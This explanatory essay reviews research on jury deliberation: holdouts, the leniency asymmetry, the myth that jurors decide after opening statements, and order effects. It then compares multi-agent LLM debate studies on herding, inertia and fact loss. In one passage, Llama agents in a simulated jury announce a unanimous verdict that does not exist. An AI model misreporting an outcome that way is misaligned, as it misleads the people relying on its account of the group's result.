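The question the jurors answered is ambiguous, though. Waters and Hans point out that some jurors may have taken it to mean the verdict they favoured before deliberation, and some may have answered as if they were free to ignore the judge's instructions on the law. A juror who was persuaded during deliberation but read the question the first way would count as a conforming dissenter. This may have happened quite often, because over 40% of the conforming dissenters said they had changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about a quarter of other jurors.

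The conformers were also less certain of their first vote than holdouts or majority jurors, and they found the verdict harder to decide. This fits either reading, because someone who is unsure should give more weight to what eleven other people think but is also easier to wear down. Dissenters of both kinds more often reported that one or two people had dominated the discussion, and they rated their juries as less open-minded. They also tended to come from juries that voted early, which may be related to the style of deliberation.

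Having an ally also seems to matter. Kalven and Zeisel noticed that juries ending with one or two holdouts had usually started with a larger minority, and inferred that a juror who resists to the end needs allies at the start. In the later survey, when a jury reached a verdict over someone's private objection, there was most often only one dissenter. When the jury hung, there were three or more about half the time. A juror might reasonably take allies' agreement as a sign of having understood the evidence, though it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

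### The pull towards acquittal

In experiments with mock juries, groups of volunteers who decide a simulated case, the verdict depends on which side has the majority as well as on the size of that majority. Hans and colleagues summarize a 1988 review by Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr, who found that a two-thirds majority for acquittal prevailed 94% of the time, but a two-thirds majority for conviction only 67% of the time. Researchers call this advantage for acquittal the leniency asymmetry.

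The standard of proof is a natural explanation for this asymmetry. The prosecution has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so a juror arguing for acquittal needs only one doubt that the others can't dismiss, while a juror arguing for conviction has to answer every doubt. If this is right, the asymmetry is evidence that the content of the discussion matters, because the same number of opponents has a different effect depending on which verdict they argue for. But a general reluctance to punish would also favour acquittal, however good the arguments were.

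Evidence that real juries lean towards acquittal is mixed. In the National Center's survey, strong majorities for conviction lost 12% of the time and strong majorities for acquittal lost 4% of the time, which is consistent with such a lean. But the difference rests on eleven reversals against three, so chance could account for much of it, and Waters and Hans found no asymmetry when they compared first votes with verdicts. Juries that start evenly divided don't lean towards acquittal either. Half of Kalven and Zeisel's 10 evenly split juries convicted, as did 71% of the 24 that Sandys and Dillehay identified.

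The asymmetry is much clearer among individual dissenters. Of 167 jurors who would have acquitted when most of their jury wanted to convict, 35% held out and hung the jury, compared with 12.5% of the 184 who would have convicted when most wanted to acquit. Kalven and Zeisel had concluded from a small sample of hung juries that the two kinds of minority were about equally likely to hold out. Justice Byron White relied on that conclusion in 1972, when the Supreme Court allowed states to accept non-unanimous verdicts.

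These results may be compatible if jurors who favour acquittal are better at refusing to convict than at converting everyone else. In mock juries, which often have little time and no real defendant, their resistance may be enough to tip the group towards acquittal. It may be less effective in real juries, where jurors have to live with having released someone and the majority can keep talking for days.

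### Signs of herding and stubbornness

Burghardt, Rand and Girvan (2017), in *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations*, tried to infer what happens in the jury room without asking jurors. They used the final vote and the length of deliberation from each of a set of civil trials in Oregon and California, where three-quarters of the jurors have to agree on a verdict. They then looked for a simple model of changing opinions that would reproduce both the votes and the deliberation times.

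Their best model advances in one-minute steps. At each step the computer picks one juror at random, who reconsiders with probability 1 − s, where s is the juror's stubbornness. Stubbornness grows the longer the juror has held the current opinion, but more slowly while the jury is too divided to return a verdict. A juror who reconsiders adopts the majority's opinion with probability p and the minority's with probability 1 − p. After each step the jury may stop, and it is more likely to stop once enough jurors agree.

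Burghardt and colleagues then removed parts of the model to test which ones improved the fit. The fit got worse when they set p to 0.5, which removes the pull of the majority (they call this herding), and when they removed the growth in stubbornness. Models in which jurors vote independently also fitted poorly, except in one group of long California trials, where such a model fitted best.

These findings suggest conformity and inertia but don't prove them. The model leaves out the evidence and the jurors' arguments. When most jurors favor the side with the better case, a juror persuaded by that case looks the same as one who follows the crowd. Similarly, a juror who has held an opinion for three hours may be stubborn, or may have heard and answered every objection. Burghardt and colleagues never saw a vote change, and they acknowledge that other models might fit as well.

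In the jury records, deliberation time grew roughly with the square root of trial length, so a trial four times as long led to about twice as much deliberation. This had little to do with how the final vote divided. The pattern is hard to explain if jurors were only finding out which side had the majority, since that should take no longer after a long trial than after a short one. Going back over the evidence would take longer, although jurors might also feel that a long trial deserves a long discussion.

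### The claim that jurors decide after opening statements

A stronger version of the ratification story, popular among trial lawyers, is that about 80% of jurors make up their minds after the opening statements, in which each side's lawyer outlines what the evidence will show. If so, the evidence would matter as little as the deliberation. People who repeat the claim often credit it to Kalven and Zeisel.

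They found no such thing, and Zeisel eventually wrote *A Jury Hoax* (1987) to put an end to the story. "We never made such a discovery; we never even asked the question," he wrote, adding that the words "opening statement" appear nowhere in the book's 438 pages. He suspected that people had confused the claim with the finding about first ballots. Jurors cast those ballots after hearing every witness and both closing arguments, not just the opening statements.

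Zeisel thought opening statements had some value. Steptoe's *Opening Statements in Complex Business Litigation*, a law firm's guide, quotes his view that when an opening seems to have won a case, the weight of the evidence it previewed deserves the credit. A jury that hears an accurate summary and then the evidence may well reach the verdict the summary suggested. First ballots raise the same problem, since an early opinion can predict a verdict without causing it.

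The debunking has had limited success. In 1989 the jury consultant Donald Vinson and the lawyer Robert Hanley published a reply to Zeisel, *Do not ignore this opening statement*. In 2024 The Conversation's *What I teach Harvard Law School students about opening arguments* still said that 65% to 75% of jurors decide after the openings, and attributed the figure to academic psychologists. The introduction to *Designing an Effective Opening Statement* (2024), a booklet from the National Institute for Trial Advocacy, calls the 80% figure a myth, but one of the essays that follow cites unnamed studies as showing that some jurors, "if not a majority", decide after the openings.

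In the law review article *Beginning the Trial Without Becoming an Outlaw*, Crump (2026) similarly repeated a figure of between 30% and 75% from a trial manual that credits it to Kalven and Zeisel. The journal's editors added a note calling the attribution a well-documented fabrication.

Actual measurements are far lower. Among felony jurors, 9% began to lean toward a side during the openings, which is much less than deciding. *Do Jurors Decide After Opening Statements?* (Polavin, 2022) reports figures from a trial consultancy's own mock trials. In one set of twelve trials with 337 jurors, 27% kept the same leaning from the openings to the end, and in another set of ten trials with 319 jurors, 33% did. These are rough estimates, because the company sells advice on persuading juries and its jurors weren't deciding real cases, but it asked jurors repeatedly during the trial instead of relying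 on their memories afterwards.

In those mock trials, jurors' leanings changed more when the two sides disputed the facts than when they disputed only how to interpret them. This is roughly what one would expect if jurors were updating on the evidence, because testimony adds more when the facts are in doubt.

Early leanings can bias jurors without determining their final verdicts. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes an experiment in which Carlson and Russo gave 126 students a mock civil case and 122 others a mock criminal case. All first watched a video, made for Wisconsin jurors, that warned against hasty conclusions. As they read, they noted which side each piece of evidence supported and which verdict they currently favoured. Three-quarters showed some distortion, reading new evidence as more favourable to the side they already preferred.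 Such a juror can still change sides, but needs stronger evidence to do so than someone who had not yet begun to lean.

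## Verdict-driven and evidence-driven deliberation

In *Inside the Jury* (1983), a book about 69 mock juries, the social scientists Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington named two styles of jury deliberation. A verdict-driven jury votes early to find out where everyone stands, and its members then argue in factions, each for its own verdict. An evidence-driven jury puts off the vote, starts with a fairly united discussion of what happened, and turns to the possible verdicts later. If announcing a view makes people hold it more firmly, an evidence-driven jury should leave its members more room to change their minds.

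### One murder trial, 69 juries

*Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (Saltzburg, 1985) describes the experiment. The jurors came from the jury pools of three Massachusetts counties, where at least three-quarters of the people asked had volunteered. Each group of twelve watched the same videotaped re-enactment of a real trial. Frank Johnson had stabbed Alan Caldwell outside a bar, hours after Caldwell had threatened him with a razor. The jurors could choose first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter or not guilty. A third of the juries needed a unanimous verdict, a third needed ten votes and a third needed eight. Every juror wrote down a preferred verdict before the filmed discussion began.

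Two coders went through all the recordings and noted who spoke, when the jurors voted, how much they relied on the evidence, and how accurately they stated the facts and the law. To check that the judgements were consistent, one of them recoded a sample months later, and other coders independently coded the same sample. According to Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 28% of the juries voted immediately and built their discussion around the verdict options, 35% voted only after a long and systematic review of the evidence, and 38% mixed the two styles.

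The discussions clearly affected the verdicts. Before deliberating, about a quarter of the jurors favoured second-degree murder, and manslaughter was the most popular choice. Yet 39 of the 69 juries convicted Johnson of second-degree murder. Saltzburg concludes that the groups reached different results from the individuals, which is hard to explain if they only ratified early verdicts. But compromise could produce much the same verdicts. If we leave out the undecided jurors and rank the rest from harshest to most lenient, the middle juror falls in second-degree murder, close to the border with manslaughter. Factions that met halfway would often have settled on second-degree murder without convincing one another.

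The two styles may also lead jurors to reason differently. Jurors often organise testimony into a story with characters and motives. Saltzburg writes that evidence-driven juries tend to work towards one shared story, while in verdict-driven juries each juror develops a separate story and pushes for an early vote on it.

The styles are harder to compare on length or on how jurors feel about the process, because Saltzburg's figures for these compare voting rules instead. Juries took 138 minutes on average when they needed unanimity, 103 when they needed ten votes, and 75 when they needed eight. Jurors who didn't need unanimity also rated their deliberations as less careful and less serious. Their juries voted sooner and were slightly more likely to be verdict-driven, so style may have contributed. But a jury that needs only eight votes can stop when it has eight, whatever its style. Saltzburg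 adds that most of the jurors had probably served before and knew that real juries had to be unanimous, which could have lowered their opinion of any other rule.

### What discussion corrects and what it misses

The psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth showed 216 adults in California a slightly shortened version of the same tape, with instructions based on California law. *Are Twelve Heads Better than One?* (Ellsworth, 1989) analyses the first hour of discussion in the eighteen juries they formed. Nine juries voted almost as soon as they had chosen a foreman. The other nine began with the facts, and four of those did not vote during the hour.

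The juries that waited to vote talked more, spent more time on the important issues and brought out more facts. This supports the idea, proposed by Hastie and his co-authors, that people who have voted in public feel committed to their position and spend their time defending it. Early votes did make the discussion slightly more organised, because jurors with moderate views would ask those at the extremes to explain themselves. In juries that began without a vote, the conversation wandered from topic to topic.

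Juries of both kinds dealt well with the facts. The coroner had found Caldwell's razor folded in his back pocket, which made it unlikely that he had attacked Johnson with it. In many juries someone suggested that Caldwell had put the razor away by reflex after the stabbing, or that somebody else had put it in his pocket. The jurors dropped the subject, came back to it and eventually agreed that these explanations were far-fetched. After an hour, no jury still had an important fact wrong. On a multiple-choice test about the facts, jurors answered 8.8 of 14 questions correctly, compared with 3.5 expected from guessing. They also did better than 72 people who had watched the tape but hadn't deliberated.

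Discussion of the law went much worse. The jurors' average score on eighteen true-or-false questions about the judge's instructions was 11.7, which Ellsworth found was not significantly better than guessing, and people who hadn't deliberated did equally well. When juries changed their position on a legal point, they went from wrong to right 52% of the time and from right to wrong 48% of the time. The most forceful speaker usually prevailed. In two juries, members who had voted not guilty switched to manslaughter because others persuaded them that self-defence was the same as involuntary manslaughter. These jurors were updating on the content of an argument, even though the argument was false.

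Ellsworth also found that talking about the facts rarely changed votes, because few jurors had based their verdict on a clear factual mistake. Votes were more likely to change after jurors discussed the law. The juries were good at correcting factual errors but poor at correcting legal ones, which affected votes more often. Postponing the vote seems unlikely to help, since juries that waited spent the same amount of time on the law as juries that voted early.

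These results come from one fairly simple homicide case, and none of the eighteen juries reached a verdict in the hour allowed. Ellsworth treats the juries as case studies and mostly avoids statistical tests. The experimenter had told the jurors that most juries begin with a straw vote, which may have encouraged some of the early voting.

### Whether the style makes the difference

Surveys of real jurors give a more favourable picture of deliberation. *Deliberation Quality* (Devine, Buddenbaum and colleagues, 2007) used surveys of jurors and legal professionals from 179 criminal trials in Indiana. The juries reportedly did fairly well at understanding their instructions and reviewing the evidence, but less well at gathering every member's views, adopting an evidence-driven style and avoiding factions. *Do Juries Deliberate?* (2007) examined the accounts of 267 people who had served on municipal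 criminal juries, and found that they had deliberated very competently and were more satisfied when the deliberation was better.

Jurors may describe their own deliberations too favorably, though, especially how well they understood the law. Ellsworth's jurors worked hard to understand the judge's instructions but still got many of them wrong, and people who misunderstand an instruction usually don't know it.

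In the Indiana trials, juries that reviewed the evidence more thoroughly convicted less often, even after the researchers controlled for the strength of the evidence. Careful review may have raised doubts, or jurors who already had doubts may have insisted on a careful review.

The same uncertainty affects any comparison between the two styles. If nearly all jurors agree by the end of the trial, they may sensibly vote at once and will have little left to discuss. Early votes would then coincide with short, shallow deliberations even if voting early did no harm.

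The mock juries all watched the same trial, so an unusually clear case can't explain why some voted first. Ellsworth's jurors also disagreed from the start. In an average jury, about six members favoured manslaughter, two favoured second-degree murder, two favoured acquittal and one favoured first-degree murder. But the juries chose their own style, and more careful groups may have been less likely to vote first. Ellsworth noticed that a few jurors opposed starting with a vote because the judge had advised them to stay open-minded. A jury with such members might have had a better discussion no matter when it voted.

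Groups that choose different deliberation styles may also differ in other ways, so researchers have to assign the style to isolate its effect. Tatsuya Kameda did this in 1991 with a civil case that depended on two legal criteria. As Devine, Clayton and colleagues describe the experiment, members of some juries formed personal judgements before any discussion, while other juries considered the criteria one at a time as a group. The procedure affected the verdicts, in opposite directions depending on whether the law required both criteria or only one.

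The way a jury votes can change the outcome without any juror changing their mind. Suppose a company is liable only if it was careless and its conduct caused the injury. One juror accepts both points, a second accepts only the carelessness, and a third accepts only the causation. If the jurors vote on the verdict, the company wins two to one. If they vote on each point separately, both points pass two to one and the company is liable.

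Kameda's experiment is good evidence that deliberation style can change verdicts, but it doesn't show which style produces better ones. Devine, Clayton and colleagues note that the juries worked under severe time limits. The claim that evidence-driven juries deliberate better rests mainly on studies of groups that chose their own style.

### Twelve agents in a jury room

Most multi-agent debates are verdict-driven by design. When every agent answers before reading the others' answers, the discussion starts from stated positions, and a model may stick to its earlier answer when that answer is in its context.

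Ellsworth discarded one mock jury because a member, an amateur actor, had recently starred in *12 Angry Men* and dominated the discussion with arguments from the play. In a May 2026 study, Ersoz cast twelve AI agents as the jurors from the film. Each agent had a case file with eight pieces of evidence. A separate model call chose each speaker, and the jurors declared their votes after every twelve turns. A run ended as a hung jury if three polls in a row showed no change.

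Ersoz compared three sets of instructions. The baseline prompts assigned the film's opening votes, eleven for guilty and one for not guilty. The second set removed these votes. The third kept them but told the agents to weigh all the evidence fairly and to update their position if a counter-argument was sound. The table shows the average number of vote changes per run, over three runs.

| Instructions | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Scout |
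|---|---|---|
| Assigned first vote | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No assigned first vote | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Assigned first vote and advice to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |

GPT-4o jurors changed their votes three times across three runs with assigned votes and twice without them. Llama-4-Scout, a Meta model with public weights, went from six changes to ten without the assigned votes and to eighteen with the advice to be open-minded. Only one of the eighteen runs reached a verdict, an acquittal by a Llama jury without assigned votes after six vote changes. Six changes can convert at most six jurors, so at least half of that jury must already have favoured acquittal when its votes were first recorded, unlike the jury in the film.

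The agents without an assigned vote weren't really free to decide either. Their character descriptions still called Juror 3 "absolutely certain the boy is guilty" and said that Juror 8 was the only one to vote not guilty at first. Testing how firmly the models hold their own opinions would require jurors without personalities that imply a verdict.

The film is also a poor standard for human behaviour. Devine, Clayton and colleagues pooled results from many studies, including 25 twelve-person juries that began with eleven members for conviction and one for acquittal. Twenty-three convicted, two hung and none acquitted. All twelve of the AI juries that started with this split hung. The agents differed from people mainly because the lone dissenter and the majority both held out, whereas a human dissenter in this position usually gives in. This is better evidence of inertia than of a special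 failure to recognise good arguments, and the prompt encouraged that inertia by describing Juror 8 as "unshakeable".

Ersoz attributes the difference between the models to training on human ratings of their answers, and argues that GPT-4o is more rigid because it had more of this training. Comparing two models can't establish this, because they also differ in size, data and design, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed exactly how it trained GPT-4o. Comparing versions of one model from before and after this training would be a much better test. Some of Llama's extra vote changes may also not reflect open-mindedness. Its agents sometimes announced a unanimous verdict when there wasn't one, or ended a speech with "THE END", as if they were writing a film script. Both models are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

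### What a defendant's statement changes

In a larger experiment, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, September 2026) tested 20 models as lone jurors on JuryBench, its new set of 500 invented criminal cases. Each model played jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and chose a charge or a verdict of not guilty, once with a defendant's statement of about fifteen sentences and once without. The severity of the verdict stayed the same in 68% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

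Wu compares this with the myth that 80% of human jurors decide after the opening statements. The comparison would be misleading even if the myth were true, because Wu describes the two decisions as answers to different prompts, one with the statement and one without. The model wasn't reconsidering an earlier vote in either case, so the experiment can't show inertia, even when the two verdicts match.

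It is closer to a test of the counterfactual criterion, because it checks whether the verdict would have been different without the statement, and usually it would not have been. This may be reasonable, since the statements were mainly meant to win sympathy or justify what the defendant had done, and the facts and physical evidence stayed the same.

The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. With the statement, GPT-5.5 was more lenient in 8.8% of cases and harsher in 9.0%, which random variation alone could produce. Gemini 3 Flash was more lenient in 15.0% and harsher in only 5.3%, so the statements probably did influence it. For most models, a statement helped the defendant more when the juror's assigned politics suited the defendant's background. This suggests that some of the changes came from sympathy for a similar person, not from the strength of the defence.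 JuryBench has no group discussion, so it can't show whether other jurors would correct this bias or reinforce it.

### Facts that disappear during discussion

Ellsworth's jurors knew the facts better than people who hadn't deliberated, but the agents in *The Deliberative Illusion* (June 2026) mentioned fewer facts the longer they talked. The researchers used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news articles, each with a yes-or-no question. They broke each text into short factual statements and marked as critical those that could change someone's answer. Every agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer, and wrote an opening post that was supposed to mention all its facts. The agents then read one another's posts and updated their own for three rounds.

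Almost every critical fact appeared in at least one opening post. After three rounds of discussion on the news questions, in which every agent read every other agent's posts, 32% of the critical facts still appeared in any post by GPT-4.1 agents. The figure was 65% for Gemini 3 Flash and about 72% for Qwen 3.5 Flash. Repeated rewriting explains only part of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their posts without reading anyone else's, the share of critical facts that survived fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 68 points in the full discussion.

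The prompts made such losses likely. After the opening post, each agent saw its own previous post and those of its peers, but not the original list of facts, and had to write a single paragraph. If every agent left out a fact in the same round, none of them could bring it back. A human juror can still remember the razor an hour after last discussing it. When the researchers tested the three models on news articles, GPT-4.1 wrote the shortest summaries, which may help explain why it lost the most facts.

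Giving agents the full evidence in every round should avoid much of this problem, but it is not enough to make them change their minds, at least when they play fixed characters. Ersoz's agents had the case file throughout and cited at least six of its eight pieces of evidence in every run, yet they rarely changed their votes. Runs in which they cited more evidence didn't have more vote changes.

*The Deliberative Illusion* found that when agents were told to hold firmly to their original views, groups remained more divided but lost facts at about the same rate. Mixing models preserved facts somewhat better. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts on the news questions, compared with 36% for groups made up of three GPT versions.

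Losing facts could lead a group to the wrong answer, but the study's test of this is less convincing. The researchers chose moral cases on which people largely agreed and which a single model had judged correctly after reading the full description. Groups of agents got about 19% of them wrong. Because the single model had got them all right, the groups could only match it or do worse. The test doesn't show how often discussion would have corrected the single model's mistakes on other cases.

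### Delaying the first answer

The agents in *The Deliberative Illusion* all began with an assigned answer, so the study can't show whether an evidence-driven discussion would have kept more of the facts. Ersoz's runs without assigned votes come closer to testing this kind of discussion, because the agents spoke twelve times before the first poll. But agents could still announce a verdict in their opening sentence, and the character descriptions gave most of them one. Those runs tested the effect of removing assigned votes, which is different from requiring a group to review the evidence before anyone takes a side.

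A fairer comparison would randomly assign groups of agents, without characters or sides, to one of two procedures. Half the groups would answer first and then debate. The other half would spend the early rounds listing the evidence and what each piece implies, without giving verdicts, and then vote. Both halves would need to get the same material and write the same amount of text, since extra reasoning alone might improve the answers.

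Such an experiment could also test whether an early vote itself makes minds harder to change. The mock juries could not isolate this effect, because every juror in the Massachusetts and California studies marked a private verdict before entering the jury room. Even the evidence-driven juries consisted of people who had already committed themselves on paper. With language models, researchers can ask for an early verdict in a separate call and keep it hidden from both the agent and its peers during the discussion. If those agents later changed their answers more often than agents whose first answers were visible, and did so mainly when the evidence was against them, the early vote would be partly responsible for agents keeping answers that the evidence contradicts.

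## Effects of the order of speaking, voting and evidence

Procedure can influence a verdict independently of the evidence, through an early vote or through the order in which people speak, vote or hear testimony. The effect of order is easier to test. Researchers give similar groups the same material, change only the sequence, and compare the verdicts. Groups that follow the evidence should reach each verdict at about the same rate whatever the sequence. If the rates differ, the evidence can't be the reason, because it was the same for every group.

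Under Bayes' rule, a single reasoner should also reach the same conclusion whatever order the evidence arrives in, because the rule multiplies the starting odds by one factor for each independent piece of evidence. An agent that gives answer A a probability of 0.6 starts with odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 for A. A signal that is right 80% of the time multiplies those odds by 4 if it points to A and divides them by 4 if it points to B. One signal of each kind leaves the odds at 1.5, whichever comes first.

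This test needs no answer key, so it works on moral questions as well as exam questions. But passing it proves little, because a group of agents that always ends at its model's default answer will give the same verdict in every order.

### Votes cast in turn

In experiments published in 1988 and 1989, James Davis and colleagues formed six-person mock juries whose members' private opinions they already knew, then took straw polls (informal, non-binding votes) in a planned order. A run of opposing votes could sway the jurors who voted just after it, even though they heard no new arguments during the poll.

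The switch may still be reasonable, because opinions are evidence. Suppose twelve jurors vote aloud on a question with two equally likely answers. Each juror has a private impression that is right with probability 0.7, and hears the earlier votes but no reasons. The first juror votes according to that impression. The second does too, even if their impression conflicts with the first vote, because the two then cancel out.

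If the first two votes agree, the third juror should follow them even if their own impression differs. The two votes multiply the odds by (0.7 / 0.3)², or 5.4, while a contrary impression divides them by only 2.3. The fourth juror therefore learns nothing from the third vote and should also follow the first two, as should everyone after that. Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two votes disagree, they cancel out, and the third juror is in the same position as the first.

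The first two votes are both right with probability 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. When twelve jurors vote in turn, the majority is right about 84% of the time and wrong about 15% of the time. When they vote simultaneously, the figures are 88% and 4%. If the first two jurors to vote in turn have the wrong impression, the jury will vote 12–0 for the wrong answer even if eight of the twelve have the right impression.

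Every juror in this example reasons correctly, so an order effect doesn't prove that anyone has a closed mind. The procedure loses information because nobody learns the impressions of the jurors who joined the cascade. If each juror voted and also described what they had noticed, good reasoners could use all twelve impressions and the order would stop mattering.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested 13 models in a setting much like the roll call. Each agent in turn chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. In some populations, every agent could see how many recommendations each song already had. For each model, eight separate populations of 720 agents saw these counts with the songs in random order, and eight more saw the most recommended songs first.

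The experiment also included a population without visible counts, to measure each song's appeal on its own. When songs appeared in random order, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than this independent appeal did in 12 of the 13 models. When the list put popular songs first, the early choices were the better predictor in all 13. Part of this effect reflects what agents paid attention to more than what they believed, because they could recommend only songs they had picked to read.

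Models that reason at length before answering were less susceptible. When popular songs were listed first, outcomes for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash varied slightly less between populations than they had for people in an earlier experiment. The comparison is rough because the people listened to and downloaded real music. The agents exchanged no arguments, so the results concern herding more than deliberation.

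### The order of charges and testimony

Jurors in murder trials usually consider the possible verdicts from harshest to most lenient. *Considering the Harshest Verdict First* (Greenberg, Williams and O'Brien, 1986) reports two experiments that compared this order with starting from the lenient verdicts. In both, participants who began with the harshest verdict reached significantly harsher verdicts.

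The researchers explain this as a bias in how people test a hypothesis. People treat the first verdict as the hypothesis, look for evidence that fits it, and may stop considering alternatives once they find some. In the Massachusetts stabbing case, for example, a juror who starts with first-degree murder may see Caldwell's threat with the razor as a motive for revenge, while one who starts with acquittal may see it as a reason for Johnson to fear for his life.

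The order of the evidence matters too. In 1988 Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie reported an experiment in which mock jurors heard the same testimony in different orders. Story order followed the sequence of the original events, while witness order presented the evidence one witness at a time, as in a real trial. The researchers varied the order separately for each side.

| Prosecution evidence | Defence evidence | Jurors choosing murder |
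|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

The side whose evidence was easier to follow as a story had a large advantage, although the facts were the same. When both sides presented their evidence in the same order, the choice of order made little difference. Participants gave individual verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether discussion would have removed the advantage. An evidence-driven jury might reduce it by working out each side's sequence of events before anyone votes.

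Other experiments moved the strongest evidence to the beginning or the end. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982), a different Pennington kept the structure of a criminal trial and changed the order of witnesses and of their testimony. Simulated jurors returned guilty verdicts most often when the strongest evidence of guilt came first. Carlson and Russo found a bias towards the currently preferred side, which they call predecisional distortion, as Newswise reports. That bias would produce this result.

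But most experiments on the order of legal evidence have found that later evidence counts for more. Predecisional distortion can't explain that result, though people may remember recent testimony better.

### The same models in two formats

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen tested the effect of speaking order on 1,000 moral dilemmas from Reddit, where people describe their conflicts and ask strangers who was at fault. The researchers chose the posts from early 2025 on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated the dilemmas in pairs, and could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The researchers told the models to prioritize the correct verdict and not to switch just to reach agreement.

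When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41% of dilemmas, depending on the opponent. These percentages understate the contrast because they include debates that ended at once when the models agreed. GPT-4.1 and Claude initially disagreed on 339 dilemmas. Claude changed its verdict in 282 of these (83%), and GPT-4.1 in 31 (9%).

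When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 was more likely to agree with Claude if it spoke second. The two agreed in the first round 66% of the time when they answered simultaneously, almost 90% when Claude spoke first, and only 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first. Claude therefore agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after reading its verdict than when the two answered independently, perhaps because GPT-4.1's explanation gave Claude something to object to.

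Speaking order also affected who got the blame. In three-way debates that GPT-4.1 opened and Claude closed, over 70% of dilemmas ended with the other party at fault, which was GPT-4.1's usual verdict. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate inertia from conformity. It gives each possible verdict v a score:

score(v) = θ(m,v) + φ(d,v) + α(m) × repeat(v) + γprev(m) × nprev(v) + γwithin(m) × nwithin(v)

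Here θ is how much model m favours verdict v in general, and φ is how strongly dilemma d points to it. Repeat(v) is 1 if the model gave verdict v in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so α measures inertia. The last two terms measure conformity, using counts of how often v came up in earlier rounds and how many agents have already given it in the current round. When agents answer simultaneously, the last count is always zero. The probability of a verdict is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all five verdicts.

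The fitted values are easiest to read as odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the factor doubles the odds of a verdict, and a ratio of 1 means it has no effect. The study also tested DeepSeek-V3.2, and the last row shows its coefficients converted to odds ratios.

| Model | Having given the verdict last round | Each mention in earlier rounds | Each agent already giving it this round |
|---|---|---|---|
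| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.87 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 gave verdict A in the last round and its opponent favours B. If the two answer simultaneously, the odds that GPT-4.1 repeats A are 8.31 to 1, a probability of 89%. If the opponent has just given B in the current round, the odds fall to 8.31 to 9.20, a probability of 47%. For Claude, the probability is 81% in both cases. These figures assume that A and B are the only plausible verdicts and are otherwise equally attractive, and they ignore the small effect of earlier rounds.

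The study uses "conformity" to cover more than following others regardless of their reasons. The second speaker reads an explanation along with the verdict, so a high γwithin could reflect persuasion as well as compliance. A condition that showed only the verdict would help to separate the two, but the study doesn't include one.

GPT-4.1 seems much harder to persuade once it has stated a verdict. It would have disagreed with Claude in about 34% of cases if the two had answered independently, but it disagreed in only about 10% when it read Claude's answer first. Assuming that reading Claude's answer never turned an agreement into a disagreement, GPT-4.1 adopted Claude's verdict in about 70% of the cases where it would otherwise have differed. When it had already given its own verdict, it changed that verdict in 9% of disputes.

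Claude's arguments are unlikely to have been so much better in one format than in the other, so the comparison comes close to testing whether voting early makes agents less likely to change their verdicts. However, the instructions also differed slightly and told the agents when they would speak. Because the dilemmas have no answer key, the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 changed its verdict too often in one format, too rarely in the other, or both.

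GPT-4.1 appeared stubborn in simultaneous debates but compliant in sequential ones, so results from either format alone would have been misleading. Ersoz's suggestion that training made GPT-4o rigid rests on a single jury-room format, so it may not hold in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a better candidate for being called stubborn in general, because it rarely changed its verdict in simultaneous debates and also resisted earlier speakers when taking turns.

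The format can affect a model's verdict even before the model reads any others. Gemini blamed both parties in about 25% of dilemmas when asked alone, but in only 6% to 7% in the first round of a simultaneous debate. The debate instructions alone seem to have changed its answers.

These comparisons are limited because the researchers ran each debate once and all the main models were older ones that don't reason at length before answering. When the researchers let inertia and conformity interact in the statistical model, most of the original coefficients shrank, though the differences between the AI models largely remained. When the prompt gave agreement the same weight as correctness, every AI model revised its answers more often, but GPT-4.1 was still the least flexible in simultaneous debate.

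### Order effects that accuracy scores miss

More recent experiments have mostly used questions with known answers. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (September 2026) grouped one stronger agent with two copies of a weaker model. The groups answered 798 multiple-choice questions, with the stronger agent speaking either first or last in every round. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 3 Flash.

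When the two sides would have given different answers alone and the group adopted one of them, it chose the stronger agent's answer 79.8% of the time if that agent spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The group's overall accuracy differed by only 2.3 percentage points, at 68.8% and 66.4% respectively. These disagreements made up about 45% of the questions, so the 21-point difference implies that speaking order changed which side's answer the group adopted on roughly 9% of all questions. Most of those changes had no net effect on accuracy, because the stronger agent was sometimes wrong and sometimes both sides were.

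Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias, but when the stronger agent spoke last, it also answered after two weaker agents running the same model. Those two would often have agreed with each other, much like a run of opposing votes in a straw poll. The researchers didn't test the stronger agent in the middle position, so they can't separate the advantage of speaking first from the pressure of two earlier answers.

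Telling the stronger agent to challenge flawed reasoning and resist weak counterarguments restored some of its influence when it spoke last, and raised accuracy by 1.6 points. Telling it to be accommodating lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. Some reluctance to change its answer is useful in an agent that is right more often than its peers.

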